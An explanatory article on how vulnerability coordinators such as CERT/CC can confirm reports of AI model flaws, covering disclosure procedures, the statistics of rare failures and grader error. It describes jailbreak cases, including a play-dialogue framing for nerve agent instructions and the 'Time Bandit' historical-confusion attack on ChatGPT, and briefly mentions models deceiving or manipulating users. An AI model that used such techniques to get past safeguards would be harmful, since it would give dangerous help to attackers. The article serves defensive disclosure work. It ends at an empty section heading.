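# Can vulnerability coordinators confirm reports of flaws in AI models?

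## How coordinators handle flaw reports, and what is different about AI models

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of privately telling a product's maker about a security flaw, allowing time for a fix, and then informing the public. Often the person who found the flaw and the maker manage this between themselves. When they cannot, a third party called a coordinator may pass the report along, help them agree on timing and publish an advisory. One coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It has coordinated disclosures since 1988, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it.

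Coordinators now also receive reports about AI models, for example that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions when a user words the request in a certain way. CERT/CC's procedures were developed for ordinary software, which an analyst can usually install to watch the flaw occur. With a language model, there may be nothing to install, and the flaw may appear in one answer but not the next. It is unclear how much of such a report a coordinator can confirm, meaning establish with evidence it has checked.

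### Who takes part

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the main roles. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, usually the same person, tells someone about it. The vendor created or maintains the product. For AI, this includes the company that supplies the underlying model. Deployers install the fix. The guide defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. The definition doesn't require a mistake in code, so it can cover flaws in how a model behaves.

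Reporters turn to a coordinator for several reasons. The vendor may not reply, or may have no obvious address for flaw reports. Several vendors may share the flaw, and the reporter may not know which ones. Sometimes the reporter and vendor disagree about whether the flaw exists or how serious it is, and CERT/CC says it may be able to offer independent testing in such disputes. When many vendors are willing to cooperate, each can test its own product, and the coordinator mostly has to keep them in touch. The coordinator's own ability to test matters much more in a dispute or when the vendor stays silent.

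Other countries have similar bodies, often a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, advises software makers to use national CSIRTs as intermediaries, alongside or instead of their own disclosure programmes.

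Carnegie Mellon also has a specialist group for AI, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which began work in August 2023. It takes reports through the same web form as CERT/CC, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. After about six months, its leaders said that the complexity of AI systems complicates triage and that tools for identifying AI vulnerabilities "aren't there yet", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Reports can also enter the same queue through FLARE-AI, a newer open-source website where anyone can fill in a standard report about an AI flaw and choose who should receive it. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review the reports that arrive this way and arrange disclosure where they think it is warranted,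 according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

### One bug from report to advisory

An ordinary software bug illustrates the process. In November 2026, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note (a public advisory) titled *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)*. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a numeric code, allows two spellings of some letters. For example, "é" can be a single code, or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Apple's file system treats the two spellings as the same file name, but several programs that run on it compared names byte by byte and treated them as different. One was setuptools, which Python programmers use to package their code. A developer could tell setuptools to leave a file out of a package, but versions before 83.0.0 would include it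 anyway if its name on disk used the other spelling, so a sensitive file could end up in a public download.

Reporters normally submit flaws of this kind through VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for handling cases. They fill in a form and get a tracking number by email. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, the report is then "pending", and the coordinators can question the reporter on the report's page before deciding whether to take the case.

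Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, proposed a formal protocol for handling vulnerability reports, with a common set of names for the stages a report passes through. A new report starts as *received*, and the recipient must then validate it and mark it *valid* or *invalid*. Householder recommends at least a minimal credibility check and leaves anything more technical optional. The reporter can still supply more evidence for an invalid report, though the recipient may set a timer that closes the report if none arrives. A coordinator may mark even a true report invalid because it falls outside the coordinator's remit, and a vendor may do so because the report came without a working proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that triggers the flaw.

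CERT/CC's *Report Validation* calls replicating a report's main claims "an important step", but does not require it before a case goes ahead. Analysts start by presuming that the report is credible, on the reasoning that wasting some work on a bad report does less harm than turning away a good one. They may treat it as credible if the vendor or a third-party analyst confirms the flaw. Otherwise, they weigh signs such as whether the report names the affected versions, gives enough detail to reproduce the problem and avoids exaggerating the impact. A coordinator can therefore take a case forward on a credible report without ever reproducing the flaw, which is a convenience for ordinary software but may turn out to be the norm for AI models.

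Vultron treats prioritising a report as a separate step after validation. The recipient moves a valid report to *accepted* and works on it, or to *deferred* and leaves it for later. Householder recommends leaning towards accepting reports until capacity runs out. CERT/CC declines some valid reports because the flaw is minor or it lacks the time. The recipient moves a report to *closed* when no work remains.

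Each participant tracks the state of a report separately. A coordinator must accept a report before sending it to a vendor, which then treats it as newly received and validates it again. So unless the vendor has already answered the reporter, the coordinator first judges the report without the vendor's confirmation, which is one of the two things that would settle whether the report is valid.

After accepting a report, the coordinator contacts the vendors. In the Unicode case, CERT/CC notified Apple on 20 May 2026 and other vendors over the following weeks. In VINCE, the coordinators, the reporter and the vendors share one discussion page, and each vendor can list its status as affected, unaffected or unknown and add a statement. CERT/CC adopted the shared page partly so that vendors could talk to each other with less need for a moderator, according to its *General Policy Questions*.

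Meanwhile, everyone involved keeps quiet about the flaw. This embargo typically lasts 45 days from CERT/CC's first attempt to reach the vendor. The parties can negotiate a different date, and CERT/CC may publish sooner if it sees significant evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. The Unicode note came out on 16 November, 180 days after the notice to Apple and four times the usual period. CISA and its partners warn that attackers may find the flaw independently during a long embargo, and that leaks become more likely as more parties know about it.

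CERT/CC normally shows a draft of the note to the vendors and the reporter one to two weeks before publication. The flaw also gets a CVE identifier, its number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The finished Unicode note lists several CVE identifiers, names the setuptools version that contains the fix and credits the reporter, Tomas Illuminati. It also includes an objection from the Apache Commons project, which rejected the finding for its own library and argued that any fault would lie in other people's code built on top of it. The note lists the project as "unknown". A vendor can therefore appear on the list even if CERT/CC has not found the flaw in its product.

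### Why checking software is usually cheap

An analyst who doubts the claim about setuptools can test it on a Mac. She installs the last version before 83.0.0, writes an exclusion rule using one spelling of a file name and saves a file under the other. Then she builds the package and checks whether it contains the file despite the rule. She repeats the steps with 83.0.0 to see whether the fix works. This might take an afternoon, and anyone who follows the same steps with the same versions should get the same result, including a vendor who would prefer a different one.

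CERT/CC has equipment for this sort of work. Its *Technical Analysis* describes a firewalled test network for virtual machines, simulated computers that an analyst can set up for one test and then discard. Some flaws are harder to confirm because they exist only in particular hardware, which the coordinator then needs, or in proprietary software, which requires a licence. Others depend on timing. The Unicode note, for example, covers programs that fail to lock two clashing file names and so process both in parallel, and an analyst may need several attempts to reproduce a fault like that. Even then, the analyst has the program and can run it as often as she likes.

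### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it takes all the text so far and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

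A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one spreads it out. Imagine a model that has received a request it ought to refuse, and simplify the situation to two possible first tokens: one that opens a refusal, with a score of 2, and one that opens a compliant answer, with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1 the compliant opening has a probability of about 12%. At 0.5 this falls to about 2%, and at 2 it rises to about 27%. At zero, by convention, the software always picks the top token, so this model would always open with a refusal.

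The example is artificial, but it shows a trap for anyone checking a report. A tester who sets the temperature to zero to get steady results would never see a flaw that users at a temperature of 1 meet about one time in eight. Real answers also run to hundreds of tokens, and every token drawn becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores. Two answers that differ in one early word can end up in quite different places. (Hosted models can give varying answers even at zero, for reasons that have nothing to do with sampling.)

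AI models usually receive a system prompt, which is a set of instructions, before the user's message. The vendor, or another company building on the vendor's model, writes the system prompt to set the model's role and limits. Users do not normally see it. Two apps built on the same model can have different system prompts, so one may refuse a request that the other answers.

Most people use these models as hosted products, which run on the vendor's servers and are available through a website, an app or a programming interface. Such a product may have filters that screen requests and answers, a search tool that brings in web pages, and a memory that carries over details from a user's earlier conversations. A reporter and an analyst can type identical words and still give the model different text, because the reporter's account has a history and the analyst's is new. If the analyst gets a refusal,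 she often cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter.

### Where the routine check fails

The setuptools check depended on ordinary conditions that an analyst would hardly think to write down, such as the same input giving the same output. When a model's answer involves chance, failing to reproduce a flaw once is weak evidence against the report, and reproducing it once shows that the behaviour can occur but not how often.

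A released version of conventional software also stays the same. An old release of setuptools will be identical next year if someone keeps a copy. The vendor of a hosted model, however, can replace the model, rewrite the system prompt or tighten a filter without changing the product's name. Some vendors offer dated snapshots of a model, which they say they will keep unchanged, but that promise may not cover the filters and tools around the model. The product that the reporter tested may well no longer be available by the end of a 45-day embargo.

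The analyst also had her own copy of the program, whereas every test of a hosted model runs on the vendor's machines and under the vendor's terms. Open-weight models are an important exception, since anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters, keep them fixed and control the sampling. Checking one of these models is much more like checking setuptools. But a downloaded model comes without the system prompt and filters of a hosted service that uses it, so a result from the model may not hold for the service, or the reverse.

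Coordinators have long handled reports about websites and cloud services, which they also cannot install and which the operator can repair at any time. But a flawed website usually responds the same way to the same request until the operator fixes it, so one careful test provides strong evidence. A hosted language model can respond differently to the same request even when nothing has been fixed. If the reported behaviour does not appear, the analyst may have received a different response by chance, or the vendor may have changed something without announcing it, and the analyst cannot tell which from outside.

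## What it can mean to confirm a model flaw

An analyst who checks the setuptools bug can confirm in one sitting that the flaw exists, that it will recur and that the fix works. A report about a language model contains similar claims, but evidence for one claim is often of little use in checking the next.

Imagine a reporter who writes to CERT/CC about a chatbot. It gave her instructions for making a nerve agent, she explains, after she presented the request as dialogue for a play, and she attaches the conversation. She could be claiming any or all of the following:

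1. The chatbot produced this output once.
2. It can produce the output again.
3. It does so in a particular share of attempts, say 30%.
4. The trick still works after rewording, so it is a general weakness and not one lucky prompt.
5. The trick works on other products too.
6. The output breaks a policy and could do harm.
7. The vendor's fix has removed the problem.

If CERT/CC announced that it had "confirmed the report", readers would have no way of knowing which of these it meant.

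### From one output to a success rate

The evidence for a single output is a record of the conversation. Anyone can fake a screenshot, so a link to the conversation on the vendor's website is better, and the vendor's logs would be better still if the coordinator could see them. The record also has to identify the product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name, or leave other details to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the user's location and the way the user reached the model. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products.

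A genuine transcript may still record a fluke. Suppose a reporter tried 200 wordings of a prompt, each with a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. She would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. If she sent in a wording that worked, an analyst who ran it once would still have only a 1% chance of seeing the same result, because that wording is no more effective than the others.

To show that the output can recur, someone has to obtain it again in a new conversation. A reporter who reruns her own prompt from the same account is repeating the test. That helps to rule out a fluke, but the result could still depend on something specific to her account, such as details the chatbot has stored about her. An analyst who works from the written report and gets the same behaviour from her own account has reproduced it independently. Neither of them has yet validated the behaviour's significance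 for security, which is a judgement about what someone could do with it and may not need any further runs.

Reproducing a jailbreak independently is hard. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, complains that jailbreak testing often relies on informal collections of attacks, so different organisations test different things. Many jailbreaks also take several messages, and because the model's replies vary, the analyst can't simply resend the reporter's messages. She has to improvise, and her success depends partly on her skill.

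To estimate a success rate, an analyst has to count all the trials, including the failures, and grade the outputs by a consistent rule. According to *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), reports of flaws in machine-learning models have to meet thresholds of statistical validity. A few successes are weak statistical evidence. Three successes in three trials would be unsurprising if the true rate were 95%, but would also happen about one time in five if it were 60%. The measured rate also applies only to the test conditions, such as the temperature and the system prompt.

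### Whether the weakness is general

Even a well-measured rate describes only one prompt. To test for a broader weakness, the analyst has to vary both the wording and the request itself, since the play might work in a dozen phrasings but only for questions about chemistry. She should also choose her variations before she sees any results, or she may pick prompts that happened to work, as the reporter did.

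The most worrying jailbreaks are "universal" ones, which consistently defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The research combined simple techniques that were already public. A coordinator would want to know whether a reported jailbreak is universal, since a vendor can block a single prompt without fixing the underlying weakness.

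A "universal" jailbreak works across a wide range of requests on one model, but it can still fail on another model. Only a test of a product gives direct evidence about that product, even if it shares a model with one already tested. CERT/CC would therefore need to run new tests for every vendor it wanted to list as affected in a note like the jailbreak note it published in 2025, which covered several vendors.

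Warning a vendor privately takes less evidence than naming it in public. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, may tell other developers about a security vulnerability if it reasonably believes the flaw could carry over to their systems, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. That seems a sensible threshold for a coordinator too. A vendor that receives a mistaken warning loses some testing time, but being publicly listed by mistake could damage its reputation.

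### Whether the behaviour matters

Even if the chatbot reliably gives the nerve agent instructions, the coordinator needs a policy that this behaviour breaks to call it a flaw. Longpre and colleagues, two of whom work at CERT, use a definition much like CERT/CC's but include policies on safety and other undesirable effects. Hardly anyone would dispute that giving nerve agent instructions breaks a safety policy, but not all vendors accept that a model's behaviour can be a vulnerability. NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that problems such as adversarial prompts look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE catalogue's definition. A vendor that shares this view could agree with all of the analyst's test results and still reject the report.

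Whether the output is harmful is a further question. The instructions might be wrong or leave out the difficult step, and rerunning the prompt would not reveal this, so a chemist has to judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports that would bring in outside specialists to validate the outputs. Earlier machine learning research had a similar gap between demonstrations and practical attacks. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises attack demonstrations that ignored real-world obstacles, such as getting access to the system or coping with different lighting. CSET wanted people who disclose such flaws to try harder to supply working exploits.

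A dispute in June 2026 showed that this judgement can have serious consequences. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model, so the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it. The company then cut off all public access. At the time, as Anthropic later acknowledged, there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was.

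Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) lists its four axes: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily the attacker can turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. The gain is measured against what attackers can already do. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in software that many companies used. A model that identified the flaw before it became public would have given attackers a major advantage, but one that identifies it now gives them none, because ordinary scanners and existing models can do the same. On this scale, a coordinator's correct finding that a behaviour is dangerous could go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

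### Whether the fix worked

With conventional software, an analyst who has the source code can often see why a fix works, but analysts rarely have that kind of evidence for AI models. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes AI systems as often opaque even to their developers. Analysts can observe a system's inputs and outputs, but may be unable to observe or interpret what happens in between. The paper adds that it isn't always clear what "fixing" an AI vulnerability would mean.

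The analyst must therefore judge a fix by the model's behaviour, which requires knowing how often the attack worked before. If a jailbreak originally worked in 2% of trials, 20 new attempts would all fail about two times in three even if the vendor had done nothing. A coordinator that never measured the original rate may be unable to do so once the vendor has changed the product.

The vendor may also have blocked the reporter's prompt and left the general weakness in place. As a partial solution, Transluce aims to give developers representative examples of a flaw, but may hold back some of the attack prompts to test the fix later. The developer cannot tailor its fix to prompts it has never seen. A coordinator could likewise hold back some of its own variations, although a vendor might reasonably object that it needs all the evidence to fix the flaw properly.

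How strict such a check should be depends on what vendors can achieve. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a coordinator can fairly expect a fix to block the prompts that the coordinator held back. If Google is right, a fix may only lower the jailbreak's success rate in the short term, and the coordinator should then describe the flaw as reduced, not removed.

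### The Time Bandit case

CERT/CC has already faced most of these questions in a real case. Dave Kuszmar had found a jailbreak of ChatGPT running GPT-4o and had failed to reach OpenAI himself. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January 2025, after the usual 45 days.

The "Time Bandit" jailbreak involved confusing ChatGPT about which historical period was under discussion, then moving gradually towards forbidden subjects. A user could do this by typing prompts directly, without logging in, or through ChatGPT's search function, which required an account. When CERT/CC tested the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the analysts' prompt with a message that it violated usage policies, then answered it anyway. The analysts replicated this "several times in a row" and had more success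 with some historical periods than with others.

These tests are good evidence that the behaviour occurred and could occur again. They are also an independent reproduction, because someone other than Kuszmar got the jailbreak to work. They do not provide a success rate, because CERT/CC does not say how many trials it ran. "Several times in a row" could mean several new conversations or several prompts within one. The latter would be much weaker evidence, since each answer influences the next. The remark about historical periods suggests that some attempts failed, but there are no figures for those either.

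CERT/CC describes two routes and more than one historical period, which is some evidence of a general weakness. But it doesn't list the forbidden subjects the analysts tried or report tests of any product other than ChatGPT.

The policy question was unusually easy to answer because OpenAI's own system had flagged the prompt as a violation just before ChatGPT answered it. An automatic filter can be mistaken, but this one was applying its vendor's rules, so CERT/CC did not have to interpret them itself. CERT/CC mentions instructions for making weapons or drugs and the mass production of phishing emails as possible harms, but it does not report that a specialist checked whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate enough to be useful.

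The evidence that OpenAI fixed the flaw is the weakest part of the case. CERT/CC states that "OpenAI has mitigated this vulnerability" and quotes a spokesperson, who thanks the reporter and says the company is continuing to make its models more robust. The spokesperson doesn't identify a change or claim that Time Bandit has stopped working, and CERT/CC doesn't mention testing it again. On the same page, CERT/CC lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" for both routes and says it has received no statement from the vendor.

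This may just be a quirk of record-keeping, if OpenAI replied outside VINCE. But the page doesn't make clear whether CERT/CC confirmed the fix or only passed on what OpenAI told it.

CERT/CC revised the machine-readable version of the note on 27 July 2026, almost 18 months after publication. The revision history gives no reason, and the main text appears to be the same. The only change may be the addition of links to articles in BleepingComputer and IEEE Spectrum, which are not in the January 2025 note. The revision did not resolve the question of the fix. The machine-readable version lists no products, probably because its format supports only "known affected" and "known not affected", with no entry for a vendor whose status is unknown. A company that relied on software to read it would find no affected product, even though CERT/CC's analysts had seen the jailbreak work.

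### If a flaw has to be reproducible

CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability does not require that anyone can reproduce it. Transluce's stricter policy of August 2026 defines a security vulnerability as a "reproducible vulnerability" that meets three further conditions. People must widely agree that it is undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to exploit it for meaningful benefit, in a way that could lead to concrete harm in the near term. Finally, a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Most weaknesses in a model's safeguards fall outside this definition, but Transluce includes the most severe and widely recognised ones, such as universal jailbreaks.

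Transluce puts most other problems with model behaviour, including deception and the manipulation of users, in a separate category called "behavioral flaws". It will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability before the public, and if the system is publicly available, it will generally publish within 60 days of telling the developer. For a behavioural flaw, it decides case by case whether to disclose the problem at all and whether to warn the developer first.

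A rare but serious behaviour might therefore not go through the usual process, even though the policy would still cover it. For example, an AI assistant might reveal one customer's private data to another in one of every 10,000 sessions. If "reproducible" means that an analyst can make this happen on request, the assistant has no security vulnerability under Transluce's definition, however serious the leak. That would be odd, because an attacker could use a script to open sessions until one leaked data.

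Reproducibility isn't always the condition that matters, though. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to attempt suicide once in every 100,000 conversations with suicidal users, and people have a million such conversations a week. This would happen about ten times a week. Transluce would probably class it as a behavioural flaw even if analysts could reproduce it easily, because no malicious actor is exploiting it.

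The stricter definition suits Transluce better than it would suit a coordinator. Transluce wrote its policy for flaws it finds in its own evaluations, so it has the original conversations and can keep testing until it is satisfied. CERT/CC receives reports from other people, often with much less information. If it insisted on reproducing a flaw before accepting a report, it would turn away some true reports because its analysts had been unlucky or had run too few trials.

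Transluce does not specify whether "reproducible" applies to a particular output or to the rate at which a behaviour appears. If it applies to the rate, rare behaviours can be reproducible. For example, if two teams test the data leak separately under the same conditions and both find it in roughly one session out of 10,000, they have reproduced the result, even though neither can produce a leak on demand. However, they would have to run a very large number of sessions.

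## How many trials it takes to confirm a flaw that appears only sometimes

The number of sessions depends on the success rate, the share of trials in which the behaviour appears. Call this rate *p*. A single trial fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials don't influence one another, the chance that all *n* of them fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a jailbreak works 5% of the time and an analyst runs it 20 times. The chance that she sees no success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so more than a third of such checks would fail to confirm a true report. If the jailbreak's success rate is *p*, she has a 95% chance of at least one success in *n* trials when (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 5%. The number of trials she needs is therefore ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

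| Success rate | Chance that 20 trials all fail | Trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 29,956 |

The bottom row shows the assistant that leaks private data in one session out of 10,000. An analyst would need about 30,000 sessions to be fairly sure of seeing at least one leak. To measure the leak rate to within about half its value either way, she would need to see roughly 15 leaks, which would take about 150,000 sessions.

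The analyst doesn't know *p* when she starts, so she has to decide on the lowest rate that would matter and plan enough trials to detect it.

### What a run of failures rules out

If a flaw's true rate were 1%, 300 trials would all fail to reproduce it slightly less than 5% of the time. An analyst who sees no success in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation, and it puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success. For 20 trials, the limit is 15% (14% by the exact formula). More trials lower the limit but never bring it to zero, so failing to reproduce a flaw never proves that it is absent. After 300 failed trials, the most a coordinator could say is something like "below 1% under the conditions we tested".

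A failure rate just under 1% could still mean thousands of failures a week for a popular product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They found that many queries, including jailbreaks that seem not to work, have a success rate above zero but below 1%.

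One remedy is to estimate how often each query in a small test triggers the flaw, then extrapolate from the highest rates. In one study, forecasts based on 900 queries predicted the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. However, most of the study's experiments used the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. A coordinator that sees only a hosted model's answers would have to estimate each rate by repeated sampling, which is expensive.

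A test by the safety organisation FAR.AI shows how to report a null result. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 expert-guided ones on several leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one field, such as chemical weapons. They found no universal jailbreaks for two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For these models, they reported a minimum for what an attacker would probably have to spend to find one, if one exists, and did not call the models secure.

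The caution seems right. If the 1,000 random combinations were a fair sample, the rule of three puts the share of universal jailbreaks below 0.3%. But there were more than 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

### How precise a measured rate is

If the jailbreak works in 6 of 20 trials, the measured rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. With 60 successes in 200 trials, it narrows to between 24% and 37%. Halving the width takes about four times as many trials. (Showing that a rate has changed after an update is harder still, since both measurements are uncertain.)

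Model developers have often published test scores without any such range. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate one. The usual textbook formula is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

where *p̂* is the measured rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that methods of this kind usually make the error bars much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. A coordinator will often be in that position. After 20 failures in 20 trials, the formula gives a range of exactly zero, as if the analyst had proved that the flaw didn't exist. After one success in 20, the range extends below zero, which is impossible. An alternative called the Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues used for their counts, gives 1% to 24% for the same single success.

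These ranges matter when a rule sets a minimum rate. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's AI agent, but only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". Its announcement does not give a number of trials. In ten trials, an attack with a true rate of exactly 50% would fail the test about 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would pass almost as often. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 50%, an analyst would need nine successes in ten trials, or 59 in 100.

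### Why reported successes mislead

A reporter who tries 200 wordings, each with a 1% chance of working, will get two successes on average. If she submits only one of those successes, her report shows one success in one attempt, although her full record is closer to two in 200. A coordinator can ask how many attempts she made, but usually has to take her word for it.

This selection bias can arise even when nobody hides anything. If 1,000 people each try one prompt once, and each has a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed. If only the people who succeed write to CERT/CC, the coordinator sees no failures, even though each of them has reported everything she did.

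The analyst should treat the reporter's success as a reason to test the prompt, but count only new trials when estimating how often it works. Suppose the prompt's true success rate is 1% and her own 20 trials all fail. If she included the reporter's success, she would estimate a rate of 1 in 21, or nearly 5%.

A reporter may also quote a success rate based on many attempts per request instead of one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. For the first method, the original researchers had generated 392 answers to each harmful request, used a program to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that answer was harmful. For the second, they had generated one answer per request. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at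 least once in 392 attempts, so the two scores were not comparable.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests to a version of Llama 2 without any jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They also point out that some of the requests were not really harmful. A coordinator that receives a report of an "83% success rate" needs to know whether 83% of trials succeeded or 83% of requests succeeded at least once.

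### When trials are not independent

All of this arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. Messages within one conversation are not, and new conversations from one account may not be either if the chatbot has a memory. In both cases, 20 trials can provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones would.

The choice of wording causes a similar problem. An analyst who runs ten wordings ten times each has 100 trials. But if each wording either nearly always works or nearly always fails, she has learned about ten wordings and little more. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

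1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of trials per wording and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one wording are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 100 trials are worth about 18 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws of 100 problems when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The value of *ρ* was about 0.74. The simple formula underestimated the increase by 13–21% because it ignored the limited supply of templates. The value of *ρ* may be different for jailbreaks, but a small pilot test could estimate it.

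The right test design depends on the claim being tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but the results varied more between questions on one set and more between repeated answers to the same question on the other.

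An analyst can confirm that one prompt works 30% of the time by running it 200 times. If she wants to confirm that the trick behind the prompt works that often, she would do better to write 100 wordings of the trick and run each one twice.

### When the grader is wrong

Somebody has to judge every output, and with hundreds of trials, analysts are likely to use an automated grader, usually another language model. Suppose the grader catches a share *s* of the real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is then

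*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*)

If a flaw appears in 1% of trials, 1,000 trials will produce about ten real cases. A grader that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs will flag about nine of those ten, plus about 20 of the 990 harmless outputs. The reported rate will be 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and over two thirds of the flags will be false.

The same grader would report a flaw rate of 2% for a model without the flaw. In 299 trials, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears 1% of the time, it would almost certainly produce at least one false positive. When the flaw is common, the grader would underestimate its rate, reporting 46% when the true rate is 50%.

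Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the formula. If *r* is the reported rate, the corrected estimate is

(*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This gives 1% in the example. The analyst must estimate *s* and *f* from outputs that people have also graded, and Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that allows for errors in those estimates.

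The correction is unreliable for rare flaws. Suppose people check 200 harmless outputs and find that the grader wrongly flagged four. The estimate of *f* is then 2%, with a confidence interval from about 0.8% to 5%. The reported rate of 2.9% lies inside that interval, so the flags could all be false. A simpler method is for a person to read the 29 flagged outputs and discard the false ones. She would still miss the real case that the grader missed, but she would know that the flaw exists.

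Real graders can be much worse than this one. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that take audio input, compares an automated grader with people on 500 outputs. The grader missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe outputs but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, or about 14%. In all 43, the model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. The grader agreed with people on 91% of the outputs. But if a flaw appeared in 1% of outputs, a grader with these error rates would put the rate at about 15%, and 93% of its flags would be false.

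*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for more than 6,000 outputs from four models under several kinds of jailbreak attack, and found that common automated graders were only slightly better than chance. This probably overstates the problem for ordinary use, because people labelled only outputs that another automated grader had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. But a coordinator would be judging flagged outputs too. Graders could also agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so adding more of them isn't a reliable solution. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each behaviour rather than stopping at the first.

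Results for different products may not be comparable even when the same grader is used for all of them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. If a coordinator ranked vendors on such figures, the ranking could reflect the grader's mistakes rather than a difference between the products.

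### The DEF CON test

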